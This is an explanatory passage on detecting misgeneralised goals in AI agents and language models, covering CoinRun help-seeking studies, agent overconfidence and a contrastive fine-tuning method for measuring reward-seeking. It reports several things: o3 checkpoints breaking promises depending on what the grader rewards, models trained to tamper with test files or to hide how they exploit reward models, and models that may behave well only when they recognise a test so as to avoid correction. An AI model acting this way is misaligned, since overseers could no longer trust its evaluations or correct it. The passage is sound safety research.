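Asking for help at random moments, equally often, worked significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests brought in the expert earlier. This comparison measures how useful the help was, which isn't quite the same as how well a method detects the problem. The timing of the requests is better evidence that the agent's uncertainty didn't respond to the misplaced coin.

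An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those in training, did about as well as asking at random when it used the agent's internal features, but its requests had no apparent relation to the coin's appearance.

Two help-seeking policies were trained directly on the test levels to find out how much better a method could do. The policy that received the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when one wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one. It seemed to use ledges as a cue instead of the coin.

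Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably don't represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained the second policy to earn reward, not to find coins. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which may be a slight trace of the intended goal. If the internal features don't represent the coin, no uncertainty measure computed from them can respond to it.

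*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments. Asking for help at random again worked surprisingly well, and no method was best in more than three environments. Among help-seeking policies trained on the test environments, those whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those that used only the agent's internal state in 15 of the 19. The study's CoinRun test levels were harder than the training levels but kept the usual goal, so these results mostly concern losses of competence.

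Danesh and colleagues also faced a version of the model selection problem, because they had to choose a help-seeking policy without access to the test environment. They simulated the shift by training a weaker agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as its expert. Policies chosen this way often did better than simple alternatives. But the weaker agent fails through incompetence and probably hesitates where it fails, unlike an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. A policy that does well in this simulation could therefore still miss a misgeneralized goal.

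Newer work finds that language-model agents' confidence is a poor guide even to ordinary failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its current output is not enough to identify failures in long tasks, because the signs are spread over many steps.

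### Making two goals predict different behaviour

Since two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, a better test is to create a situation where they lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, does this for language models. The aim was to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from a reward-seeker, which does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

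More varied training solved this problem in CoinRun, but it may not work against a reward-seeker. Moving the coin during training penalises an agent that runs to the end of the level, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's judgment scores highly in every training environment.

The method changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. Write a large set of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
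2. Write a second set with the two preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

If R₁ is the rate of that style when the grader prefers it and R₂ is the rate when the other party does, the measure is

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model tends to follow the grader. The styles are neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't copy an example. When early tests gave only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Giving the parties conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

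Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, as the model had favoured the grader before they modified it. This is a reason to trust comparisons between versions of a model more than a single measurement.

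They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

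| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards task completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

An evaluator who saw only the condition where the grader rewards honesty would have ranked the late checkpoint as more honest, because it broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. The ranking reverses in the other condition. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what the grader seemed to reward.

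Another check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained them to pass coding tests by tampering with the test files. One of these models shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In another, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned this kind of tampering, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

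The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the others. A model may also fail to recall the documents during a task, so a result near zero could mean that the method failed rather than that the model ignores its grader. Fine-tuning could also change the model in other ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated tasks.

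### Where goals differ from shortcuts

A goal affects a whole sequence of choices, so evaluators can learn more from an agent's behaviour than from a single prediction. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. They used some of each agent's choices to fit a score for each object, then predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct for 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had consistent preferences even where training had never rewarded a choice between the objects.

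These preferences also depended on the agents' earlier training. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Two agents with the same final training can therefore pursue different goals, so a team comparing agents needs to consider all of their training.

Evaluators can also construct test situations on purpose. A team that suspects its agent has learned to move right instead of seeking the coin can move the coin, and it knows what the agent should then do, whereas a team choosing a bird classifier for unlabelled photographs may not know which photographs are conflict examples. The difficulty is thinking of the right situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues note that many features of the world always stay the same throughout training, and a later change in any of them could separate the intended goal from the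 learned one. For example, an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for someone's social life might keep doing so after that person started to prefer video calls.

The greatest difference from a bird classifier is that a capable model may recognise a test. If it wants to avoid correction, it can behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences directly in the prompt, some models treated the conflict as a test. One decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers therefore taught the preferences through fine-tuning instead, though they warn that future models may notice the fine-tuning as well.

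Researchers can check their methods on models whose goals they know, as they do with datasets with known shortcuts. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that developers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model so that others could test their own methods.

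A contrastive test can distinguish only between goals that someone thought to compare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on models that want reward would miss similar motivations that are at least as plausible. If one of these also led a model to follow the grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the measured gap would look the same. Distinguishing that motivation from wanting reward would require another situation in which the two lead to different actions.
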